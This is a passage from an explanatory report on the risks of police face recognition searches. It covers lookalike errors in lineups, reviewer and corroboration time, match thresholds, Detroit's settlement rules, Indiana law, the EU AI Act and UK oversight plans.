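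Students wrongly picked the lookalike more than twice as often with the largest gallery. Part of the increase came from students picking somebody more often, almost as often as when the right man was there. But the lookalike's share of those picks also rose, from about 20% with the two smaller galleries, which is close to the one in six expected from guessing, to 32% with the largest.

The evidence on confidence is weaker. Argueta and colleagues conclude that larger galleries make witnesses more confident in their mistakes. Students were more confident with the 24,000-image gallery than with the 5,000-image one, but not reliably more confident than with the 500-image one. The confidence averages also include students who picked a filler, so they don't show how confident the students were about the lookalike.

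All eight men were Black. Only six of them appeared in the lineups for the largest gallery, so the 20% depends on six lookalikes, and one or two unusually close ones could have raised it a lot. The statistical tests compared individual answers and didn't allow for this. The largest gallery also came from a later version of the mugshot collection, so it may have differed in more than size. Going from 500 images to 5,000 made almost no difference.

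The error rate could still be higher in police work, because police galleries can hold millions of images and so contain closer lookalikes. The students had also studied good photographs of the man minutes earlier, whereas a shop assistant may have seen the thief for a few seconds last month. The software's top result went straight into these lineups, while in police work a reviewer has usually judged the suspect to be a match first. Argueta and colleagues think that adding a reviewer wouldn't change their conclusion, because all the top candidates look more like the offender as the gallery grows. A reviewer could even make the lineup less fair, since someone whom one person has mistaken for the offender is more likely than average to be mistaken for the offender by another.

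Real witnesses may be more cautious than students and so make fewer errors. Fitzgerald cites field studies in which witnesses picked a filler 24% of the time, less often than the students did when the man was missing. The comparison is rough because some of the field lineups included the real offender.

Colloff, Wade and Strange, who studied unfair lineups, suggest that lookalikes are hard to reject because a witness can tell two people apart only by the features that differ. They mention the case of Leonard Callace, an innocent man who had straight hair, while the culprit had an afro. A face recognition search tends to leave the witness with fewer such differences.

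An old photograph can hide differences that a witness might otherwise notice, because it doesn't show how the suspect has changed since. According to Argueta and colleagues, police used an old driving licence photograph for the lineup in Porcha Woodruff's case although they could have used a newer one, and the victim picked it.

### How much should a witness's pick count?

A witness's pick is strong evidence if witnesses pick guilty suspects much more often than innocent ones. Dividing the two rates from the lineup experiment gives a rough measure:

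Lookalike from 500 images: 54.9 / 8.2 ≈ 6.7

Lookalike from 24,000 images: 54.9 / 20.2 ≈ 2.7

Each ratio is the factor by which a pick should multiply the odds that the suspect is guilty. If half of the suspects in lineups are guilty, a pick raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 87% with the smaller gallery, but only to 73% with the larger one. If witnesses picked guilty and innocent suspects equally often, the ratio would be one, and police would learn nothing from the lineup about the suspect's guilt.

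The probability that an identified suspect is guilty also depends on how strong the case was before the lineup. With the ratio of 2.7, a pick raises a 20% chance of guilt to about 40%, and an 80% chance to about 92%. Wells, Yang and Smalarz (2015), in *Eyewitness identification*, analysed many published experiments and found that even modest changes in the share of suspects who are guilty can affect reliability more than the lineup procedures researchers usually study, such as instructions to witnesses.

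Police often hold lineups with very little evidence. McCoy and Katzman (2021), in *Raising the Standard of Evidence for Initiating an Identification Procedure*, cite a study of lineups in Sacramento in which police had no other evidence against 164 of 348 suspects (47%). In a 2011 survey, 47% of officers said they would put someone in a lineup on a hunch. Both figures are old, but they suggest that many detectives used lineups to start a case against someone.

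The American Psychology-Law Society, an association of researchers, recommends that police have evidence against a suspect before they hold a lineup. Whether a face recognition match should count as such evidence is debatable, and Indiana now requires other evidence as well. A match gives police a reason to suspect someone, but a lineup is a poor way to test that suspicion.

### Does rushing the comparison or the corroboration do more harm?

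Nobody seems to have measured how many wrong leads corroboration stops, so all the numbers in this example are assumptions. Police run 1,000 searches, and the offender is in the gallery in 500 of them. The reviewer picks at most one candidate per search.

| | Unhurried reviewer | Hurried reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Offender in the gallery (500 searches)** | | |
| Picks the right person | 70%, or 350 | 65%, or 325 |
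| Picks a wrong person | 15%, or 75 | 25%, or 125 |
| **Offender not in the gallery (500 searches)** | | |
| Picks a wrong person | 30%, or 150 | 45%, or 225 |
| **All 1,000 searches** | | |
| Right leads | 350 | 325 |
| Wrong leads | 225 | 350 |
| Share of leads that are right | 61% | 48% |

The investigator then looks for corroboration. Assume that this stops 90% of wrong leads when the investigator does it fully and 50% when they rush it, and that it never stops a right one:

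| Comparison | Corroboration | Wrong leads acted on | Right leads acted on | Share of actions against the right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | Full | 22.5 | 350 | 94% |
| Hurried | Full | 35 | 325 | 90% |
| Unhurried | Rushed | 112.5 | 350 | 76% |
| Hurried | Rushed | 175 | 325 | 65% |

Rushing only the comparison adds 12.5 wrong actions, and rushing only the corroboration adds 90. Rushing both adds 152.5, more than the sum of the two, because the investigator has more wrong leads and stops a smaller share of them.

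To test this result, suppose that rushed corroboration is much better than assumed and stops 80% of wrong leads:

Hurried comparison, full corroboration: 350 × 10% = 35 wrong actions

Unhurried comparison, rushed corroboration: 225 × 20% = 45 wrong actions

Rushing corroboration still does more harm, but only slightly. The two would be equal if rushed corroboration stopped about 84% of wrong leads.

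The result is more sensitive to how well full corroboration works. If it stopped only 60% of wrong leads, and rushed corroboration still stopped 50%, hurrying the comparison would be worse, leading to 140 wrong actions compared with 112.5 for rushed corroboration. The argument for protecting corroboration time therefore assumes that investigators use it to find evidence that can clear an innocent person. An investigator who spends three extra days showing the same photograph to more witnesses may gain very little.

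The assumptions about the reviewer seem reasonable. The figures for an unhurried reviewer are close to those for specialist examiners in the Australian passport study, though the examiners picked the wrong person less often when the right one was on the list. The figures for a hurried reviewer are closer to those for untrained people. In most of the experiments on pairs of faces, short deadlines had smaller effects than the example assumes, so it may exaggerate the harm from a hurried comparison. If it does, the real difference in harm between the two kinds of haste is larger than the example shows.

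A heavy workload doesn't necessarily make reviewers worse. In a study by Heyer and colleagues, cited by Fitzgerald, professional reviewers who did more than 50 comparisons a day at work had an error rate of 10%, compared with 24% for those who did up to ten. Practice may have helped, or employers may have given more work to the best reviewers. Neither would help an investigator with too many cases, because obtaining phone or payment records takes hours however experienced the investigator is.

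### What if the offender isn't in the gallery?

When the offender isn't in the gallery, every lead is wrong. Changing only the share of searches in which he is there, and keeping the unhurried reviewer, gives these results for 1,000 searches:

| Offender in the gallery | Right leads | Wrong leads | Share of leads that are right | After full corroboration | After rushed corroboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
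| In 90% of searches | 630 | 165 | 79% | 97% | 88% |
| In 50% of searches | 350 | 225 | 61% | 94% | 76% |
| In 20% of searches | 140 | 270 | 34% | 84% | 51% |

The reviewer is equally skilled in every row, but a lead is right four times out of five in the top row and only about one time in three in the bottom row. With rushed corroboration, half of the actions in the bottom row would be against innocent people.

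Police don't know whether the offender is in the gallery they are searching. A shoplifter with many arrests is more likely to be in a gallery of local mugshots than a tourist who has never been arrested. An investigator can sometimes make a rough guess from the crime.

Whether a larger gallery makes leads more reliable depends on whose photos it adds. Mugshots from the next county could include a thief who works across the area, while those from a distant state will mostly show people with no connection to the crime.

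Repeated searches are also risky. Suppose that the offender isn't in any of three galleries and that the reviewer has a 30% chance of picking somebody from each list. The chance of at least one wrong lead is:

1 − 0.70^3 ≈ 66%

This assumes the three chances are independent. In Robert Dillon's case, the failed searches of local mugshots and the sex offender register made it less likely that the offender was a local man with a record, which was a reason to be more careful with the name that eventually came back.

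### Can a high score show that he is there?

A candidate's rank can't show that the offender is in the gallery, because somebody is always ranked first. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) consider the similarity score alone unreliable for this purpose too.

The top score in a face recognition search is the highest of a great many, just as the tallest of a million strangers will usually be much taller than the tallest of ten. *Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) explains that the best wrong match in a search therefore scores higher than two strangers normally would. A score that would be remarkable for two photographs chosen at random can be normal for the top result of a large search.

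The meaning of a score also depends on the quality of the probe image. Pangelinan and colleagues calculated the threshold that best separated searches for people in the gallery from searches for people who weren't. It was between 0.46 and 0.52 for clear probes, and between 0.30 and 0.33 for their worst probes, which had about five pixels between the eyes. A score of 0.4 would therefore suggest that the person isn't in the gallery if the probe was clear, but that they are if it was very poor.

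Police normally have to choose a threshold before they know how good the next picture will be. When Pangelinan and colleagues applied a threshold set on clear pictures to their lowest-quality probe pictures, it matched almost no one who wasn't in the gallery, but it also rejected over 98% of the people who were. That would protect innocent people but leave police with hardly any leads, and British forces have already complained about a threshold that lost them far fewer leads.

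Even the ideal threshold for the worst probes made many mistakes. It accepted about 65% of searches when the person was in the gallery and about 35% when they weren't. When the person was in the gallery and the search passed, the top result was the right person in 66% to 84% of cases, depending on the gallery. Taking 75% as a middle value, 1,000 searches with the person present in half of them would give:

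Right people: 500 × 65% × 75% ≈ 244

Wrong people: 500 × 65% × 25% + 500 × 35% ≈ 256

More than half of the results above the best possible threshold would be wrong. The researchers made their poor-quality probe images by blurring or shrinking good mugshots, and all the pictures showed Black men, so the figures may differ for real CCTV images and other groups. But their largest gallery held only about 13,000 people, and a national gallery has many more potential lookalikes.

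Agreement between the ten versions of the software was a better sign of a correct match than a high score. With the worst probes and a gallery of about 12,900 people, all ten versions picked the same candidate in 28% of searches when the person was in the gallery and 2% when they weren't. If the person were in the gallery in half of the searches, about nine in ten of the agreed candidates would be right. But relying on agreement would miss most of the offenders in the gallery, and the versions agreed on a stranger more often with clear probes than with the worst ones.

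Bhatta and colleagues suggest checking where the candidate's other photographs rank. If one mugshot comes first only because of a similar beard or lighting, the same man's other mugshots should rank much lower. In one of their tests with clear probes, when a second picture of the top candidate ranked second, the person in the probe was in the gallery about 85% of the time. The test used equal numbers of searches with and without the right person in the gallery, so the figure would be lower if police searched mostly for people who weren't in it. The method also needs a candidate with several photographs and an investigator who sees more than a single name and score.

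## Which safeguards still work when staff and time are short?

The safeguards most likely to keep working under a heavy workload seem to be software settings, which take little or no staff time, and rules that forbid an arrest or a photo lineup until a senior officer has seen other evidence. A busy officer can more easily ignore a printed warning or sign off a colleague's match without looking. Nobody seems to have tested any of these safeguards at different staffing levels, so this judgement rests mostly on how they work and on the experience of one city, Detroit.

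It helps to ask which error each safeguard stops, how much staff time it needs, and whether anyone would notice if a busy officer skipped it.

### What did Detroit agree to change?

Robert Williams sued Detroit over his wrongful arrest and settled in June 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the terms. The court can enforce them for four years, and the police may not weaken the new protections during that time. The staff times below are rough estimates.

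| Rule | Error it should stop | Staff time | Can a busy officer skip it unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasions | Wrong leads in minor cases that get little investigation | Saves time | Unlikely, because a separate unit runs the searches |
| Reject unsuitable probe images | Matches based on too little detail | Minutes | Partly, because the rule sets no minimum quality |
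| A second examiner and a supervisor sign off each lead | The first examiner's mistakes | Minutes | They must sign, but could do so without looking |
| No photo lineup without independent, reliable evidence | A witness repeating the software's mistake | Hours | Not easily, because a supervisor must confirm the evidence |
| No arrest based only on a lead and a lineup | The arrest of a lookalike | Hours | Not easily, because two commanders must approve in writing |
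| A printed warning on each lead | An investigator treating the lead as proof | Seconds | Yes |

Only someone who saw the suspect in person may now view a lineup, a rule that would have excluded the security guard who picked out Williams. The officer running a photo lineup must not know who the suspect is, and the lineup can't include the photograph the search returned.

Investigators must also attach the lead report to any warrant request, so a judge can see how poor the probe image was. The report shows the original and edited probe images, lists their defects, and gives the number and dates of the candidate's other photographs in the database.

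Detroit already had some of these rules when its police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023. BridgeDetroit, a local news site, reports that the city's 2019 policy treated a match as only a lead and required a supervisor's approval. In Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the police department says the policy it adopted after Williams's arrest included "three independent sign offs". The two accounts differ on when the policy began, but both put it before Woodruff's arrest. Her case shows why the rule against relying on a lineup matters more than another approval. Police had a lead and a witness who picked her from a lineup, so they could believe they had corroborated the match.

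The new rules still have a weak point. The form for recording other evidence lists "witness statements" beside DNA and fingerprint matches. An officer could tick that box for a vague description that fits hundreds of men, and the two commanders would have to notice that the description was too weak.

### Did Detroit improve its practice or just lose leads?

Detroit police now run very few face recognition searches. The 2023 and 2024 figures below come from the Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025), and the others come from BridgeDetroit.

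| Year | Searches | Searches that produced a possible match | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 115 | About 69 | 60% |
| 2023 | 102 | 40 | 39% |
| 2024 | 27 | 15 | 56% |
| 2025 | 9 | 1 | 11% |

Detroit's searches fell by 91% between 2023 and 2025. The police department credits the settlement and the policy changes that followed in August 2024, but the fall must have started earlier. At the 2023 rate of 8.5 searches a month, Detroit would have passed its 2024 total by early April, before its police board approved the new rules. The lead report form has a revision date of December 2023, so the department may have tightened its practice before it settled. Woodruff's arrest and lawsuit could also have made detectives more cautious.

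Crime fell too, but not nearly enough to explain the change. Homicides dropped 35% between 2023 and 2025, according to the City of Detroit's *Mayor Sheffield joins law enforcement, community partners to announce another historic drop* (2026). The search counts cover only requests the unit fulfilled, so they don't show whether detectives made fewer requests or examiners refused more.

If detectives had simply become more selective about pictures, a larger share of searches should have produced a match. The share rose in 2024 and then fell to 11%, but nine searches are too few to show a trend.

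It's also hard to tell whether officers follow the rules once they have a name. The Detroit Police Department's *Weekly Report on Facial Recognition* (2025) recorded no policy violations that year up to mid-December. But one lead all year can hardly have tested the limits on arrests and lineups. BridgeDetroit mentions no wrongful arrest after Woodruff's, but the three it lists were spread over about four years, and such cases can take a long time to become public.

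Detroit produced 39 fewer leads in 2025 than in 2023. If half of the missing leads would have been correct, which is only an assumption, the city lost about 20 useful ones. It recorded 2,094 homicides, non-fatal shootings, sexual assaults and robberies in 2025. Even if each useful lead would have solved a case that otherwise stayed unsolved, the loss would be:

20 / 2,094 ≈ 1% of those crimes

A change that small would be almost impossible to see in the share of crimes that police solve. The police chief put that share at 59% for homicides in 2024, according to *Detroit leaders and police tout drop in violent crime statistics in 2024* (FOX 2 Detroit). In October 2025 the mayor said it was "well above 60 percent" for both homicides and non-fatal shootings, according to *Detroit Announces Drop in Carjackings and Homicides in 2025* (Lengel, 2025). So there is no sign that Detroit solved a smaller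 share of these crimes as searches fell. But detectives also had fewer new cases, and prosecutors were working inside seven police precincts, so the figures can't show that the lost leads were worthless.

Detroit probably avoided some wrong leads but also lost some correct ones, and nobody has published records showing how many of each. The police department told BridgeDetroit that it has no figures on arrests or convictions that followed a face recognition search. The settlement required the department to audit arrests and warrants that followed leads between 2017 and August 2023 and look for independent evidence in each case. It has finished the audit but could not immediately give BridgeDetroit a summary.

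Detroit wasn't short of staff either. The city says it had filled 2,634 of its 2,672 posts for sworn officers, or 99%. Under the same rules, an understaffed force might search less, as Detroit did, or fill in the forms carelessly.

### Why might a barrier work better than a warning?

Indiana has put one of these barriers into state law. If police used face recognition to identify a suspect, they may not hold a lineup without other evidence "to support a belief that the suspect committed the crime", according to the Indiana Code's *Use of facial recognition technology* (2025). The law took effect on 1 July 2025, according to the Indiana Office of Court Services' *Eyewitness identification procedures* (2025), though Argueta and colleagues date it to 2026.

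Barriers like this have an advantage over warnings when time is short. An officer who has no time to look for other evidence can't go on to the lineup, so a mistaken witness can't pick out an innocent lookalike. A warning such as "investigative lead only" doesn't stop the same officer from going ahead. Jacksonville Beach's policy contained a similar warning when the city's investigator pursued Robert Dillon. If the complaint in that case is accurate, the investigator had no evidence except the match, so a rule like Indiana's would have stopped the lineup.

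But the Indiana rule is weaker than Detroit's. An early draft required a basis "independent of" face recognition, but a committee changed this to "other evidence, in addition to" face recognition, according to the Indiana General Assembly's *Senate Bill No. 141* (2025). A detective might argue that his own comparison of the two photographs counts as additional evidence, although it depends on the same resemblance. The law also restricts only lineups, so it wouldn't have helped Angela Lipps, whose case did not depend on one.

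The Indiana Code includes an exception that could matter to short-staffed forces. If the lineup procedures are "impossible or impracticable", police may use an alternative approved by the state's law enforcement training board. The committee's version would have required any alternative to keep the officer running the lineup from knowing who the suspect is, but the final law dropped that condition. A small department would have the most reason to seek an exception, because it may struggle to find an officer who knows nothing about the case.

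Defendants can use a breach of the rules to argue that a witness misidentified them, but only if they learn about the face recognition search, so the Detroit settlement requires police and prosecutors to tell the defence about it. No figures seem to exist yet on how Indiana's law has affected lineups or arrests.

Warnings may still help investigators who don't know the rule. Detroit's lead report includes a warning that a result "will always be false" when the suspect has no photograph in the database, which is more useful than just calling the match a lead. This warning costs almost nothing to print, but no study cited here measures whether investigators who read such a warning look for more evidence.

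### Should the second reviewer know what the first one chose?

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act will require extra checks in some cases when a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. In those cases, nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it.

Police may not have to follow this rule, because the article allows EU or national law to waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A government with overstretched police forces could argue that a second reviewer is too expensive, even though hurried reviewers most need checking. The start date for systems of this kind has also moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, so there are no results to assess yet. Biometric Update's *Tighter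 policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* linked to news of a provisional deal to postpone the Act's rules for high-risk systems, and the final change took effect in July 2026.

Working separately is important because a second reviewer who sees which face a colleague chose may be swayed by it, as Howard and colleagues' experiment suggested. Detroit's settlement requires a second examiner to confirm each lead but doesn't require anyone to hide the first examiner's choice, although it does require this kind of blindness for photo lineups.

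In a blind check, the second reviewer would get the probe image and the full candidate list in a new order, without knowing whether the first reviewer had picked anyone. The software would reveal the answers only after both reviewers had saved theirs. It could also record how long each reviewer spent, so that a supervisor could notice someone accepting or rejecting 20 faces in five seconds.

This takes longer than confirming a colleague's choice. At ten seconds per face, a list of 20 takes 200 seconds, compared with ten seconds for a single pair. For a team with 14 cases a day, which was about Cheshire's workload in the summer of 2024, the extra time would be:

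14 × 190 seconds ≈ 44 minutes a day

A team of three could probably manage that check, but one person with a long queue could not, because it requires a second person.

Requiring both reviewers to agree would also lose some correct leads. If each finds the right person 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent, both will find that person in only 49% of searches. The actual loss should be smaller, because they will tend to find the same easy faces. They will also tend to accept the same close lookalikes. No published experiment seems to have compared blind and open second checks of police candidate lists.

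### Which changes to the software would help?

Shorter candidate lists save the most time. At ten seconds per face, cutting a list from 50 faces to ten saves 400 seconds, or an hour a day for someone who reviews nine lists a day. Heyer and colleagues also found that people made fewer false identifications with short lists, which supports the change. But a shorter list may leave out the right person, especially if the probe image is poor. The software could let reviewers ask for more faces and record why.

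Hiding candidates' arrest histories from the reviewer also takes no staff time, and such details strongly influenced which candidates people picked in Stewart and Kukucka's experiment. The investigator should still see these details later, because a candidate who was in prison at the time of the crime has an alibi.

The evidence for hiding similarity scores is mixed. Random scores distorted people's ratings in one experiment, but Carragher and Hancock found that real scores improved accuracy. Software could show the score only after the reviewer has recorded a decision. This would keep the first judgement independent while still letting the reviewer use the score, though nobody seems to have tested it with candidate lists.

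A higher threshold returns fewer lookalikes, so the reviewer has less to do. An individual officer can't skip it, but police leaders can lower it, as they did in 2024. The mistakes that still get through are harder for people to catch, and Edakoth and colleagues suggest planning reviewers' training with this in mind. They note that the main international standards for testing biometric systems don't assess how well people review the results. A force that raises its threshold should not use the saved time for more searches, because the remaining lookalikes need longer review.

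A minimum standard for image quality would stop reviewers from judging faces they can hardly see. The software could check the distance between the eyes automatically, although that wouldn't detect a shadow or a turned head. But Merino and colleagues' algorithm still did well on pictures so small that people's accuracy was close to chance, so rejecting all such pictures would lose correct leads. A force could allow the search but require stronger evidence before anyone acts on the result. That would protect innocent people only if the investigator had time to find the evidence or had to drop the lead without it.

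Reviewers also need an explicit "no match" option, and managers need to treat it as a normal result. Detroit's weekly reports do this by counting searches that produced no lead, which were seven of the eight searches listed by mid-December 2025. The option isn't enough on its own. Untrained people in the Australian passport experiments had it and still often picked someone when the applicant wasn't among the faces shown. Adding one test list with a known answer for every 20 real lists would increase the work by 5%. It would show which reviewers rarely reject a list and give them the feedback that prevented the drift towards answering "same" in earlier experiments. No police force seems to have tested this.

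The case for specialist units is stronger because trained examiners get better results. All of Detroit's searches go through one unit, and the Detroit Police Department says the FBI trains its examiners. Edakoth and colleagues point out that many organisations use reviewers without formal training, or don't give reviewers enough time to compare individual features fully. A unit takes this work away from investigators with full caseloads, but it can become a bottleneck. It also helps only if investigators have to use it. According to Mike Neville, Thames Valley Police didn't consult its super-recognisers about Alvi Choudhury.

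None of these changes gives investigators more time to corroborate leads. Suppose a lead takes four hours to check properly and a team can spare 80 hours a month. The team can then check 20 leads a month. If searches produce 40, it must leave half unchecked or spend only two hours on each. Limiting searches to serious crimes, as Detroit does, is one way to keep the number of leads low enough for investigators to check.

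### What is the UK planning?

On 4 November 2026, the UK government announced plans for a new law on police face recognition and an independent body to oversee it. They had been in preparation for more than a year:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The government first announces a legal framework |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Public consultation, with 13,845 responses |
| May 2026 | The King's Speech places the framework in the Police Reform Bill |
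| July 2026 | The Home Secretary tells a House of Lords committee that the policy isn't settled |
| November 2026 | The government publishes its response and plans |
| 2027 | New software for retrospective searches due to become available |

The coverage cited here gives no start date for the law or the regulator. The regulator will combine and expand existing oversight roles, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* (2026). It will also help write a code of practice.

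Accounts of the regulator's powers differ. Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight* says the regulator could pause deployments. IBTimes UK's *UK Home Office Plans Facial Recognition Rollout To Target Unlawful Re-Entry* (2026) describes enforcement action that might lead to a court injunction. If the regulator has to go to court, it will probably act more slowly.

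A regulator could make some failures harder to hide by demanding the required audits, which most forces in England and Wales didn't show they had carried out. But several of the announced rules seem aimed at live cameras. For example, officers would need grounds to believe that wanted people may be in the area, a requirement with no obvious equivalent for a search at a desk.

The government also wants independent tests for bias, and says the new Idemia software has already done well in one. But better software can't corroborate a match, and none of the coverage mentions a ban like Detroit's on arrests based on a match alone, or a limit on how many leads an investigator handles. Simon Randall, who runs the video privacy company Pimloc, complained that safeguards had been promised but not spelled out.

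The government also seems unlikely to restrict searches to serious crimes. Many people who answered the consultation wanted face recognition to be exceptional rather than routine. The government replied that the seriousness of the crime should be one factor among several, according to Biometric Update's *UK plan to use LFR for immigration control tests limit of proportionality*.

### Should police stop using face recognition?

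Police argue that strict rules and bans let offenders go free. Michigan State Police say that without face recognition, examiners would have to analyse images by hand, "resulting in lengthy, inefficient, and costly investigations", and that the public would face a greater risk of crime. British forces made a similar argument against the higher threshold. Some of the leads they lost must have been correct, and victims are also harmed when their attackers stay free.

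Police argue for face recognition mostly by counting leads rather than solved crimes, which weakens their case. Detroit can't say how many convictions its searches produced, and British inspectors found that forces often couldn't show what their searches added. Police have also been too confident in their safeguards. In December 2025, the Home Office's *Summary* said police were confident that training and established practices protected the public from the software's bias. Within a year, inspectors had found investigators who didn't know that a match isn't evidence.

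Some campaigners want a complete ban. Ramis Wadood, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), welcomed the fall in Detroit's searches to nine but told BridgeDetroit that the number "should be zero", because he considers the technology unreliable, especially for people with darker skin. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls the Detroit rules the best in the country but describes any police use as "deeply problematic". Woodruff's arrest supports the argument that written rules aren't enough. A ban takes no staff time to follow, although officers could still break it.

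Face recognition software does well on good pictures, and police made other mistakes in the known wrongful arrests, so calling the technology simply unreliable is too broad. A ban would prevent wrongful arrests that start with a face recognition search, but detectives would still show pictures to colleagues and witnesses, who make mistakes too.

Other campaigners accept limited use. Twelve British groups, including Big Brother Watch and Liberty, have proposed minimum protections instead of a complete ban, according to Computer Weekly's *Civil society*. For retrospective searches, they want police to use only lawful, up-to-date images and no composites such as police sketches. These rules would improve the images used, but someone would still have to check the match.

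A force could impose a moratorium on retrospective face recognition searches until it had trained its investigators and could record what happened to each lead. Essex Police did something similar with live face recognition in March 2026, when it paused its cameras over concerns about accuracy and bias. It later revised its procedures and said it was confident that it could resume, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape*.

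Whether to pause face recognition searches depends largely on how many crimes they solve that police wouldn't otherwise have solved, and how many innocent people they put at risk. Neither number is known. But a force that can't spare the hours to corroborate its leads should lose less by pausing, because under a rule like Detroit's it couldn't make arrests on most of those leads anyway.
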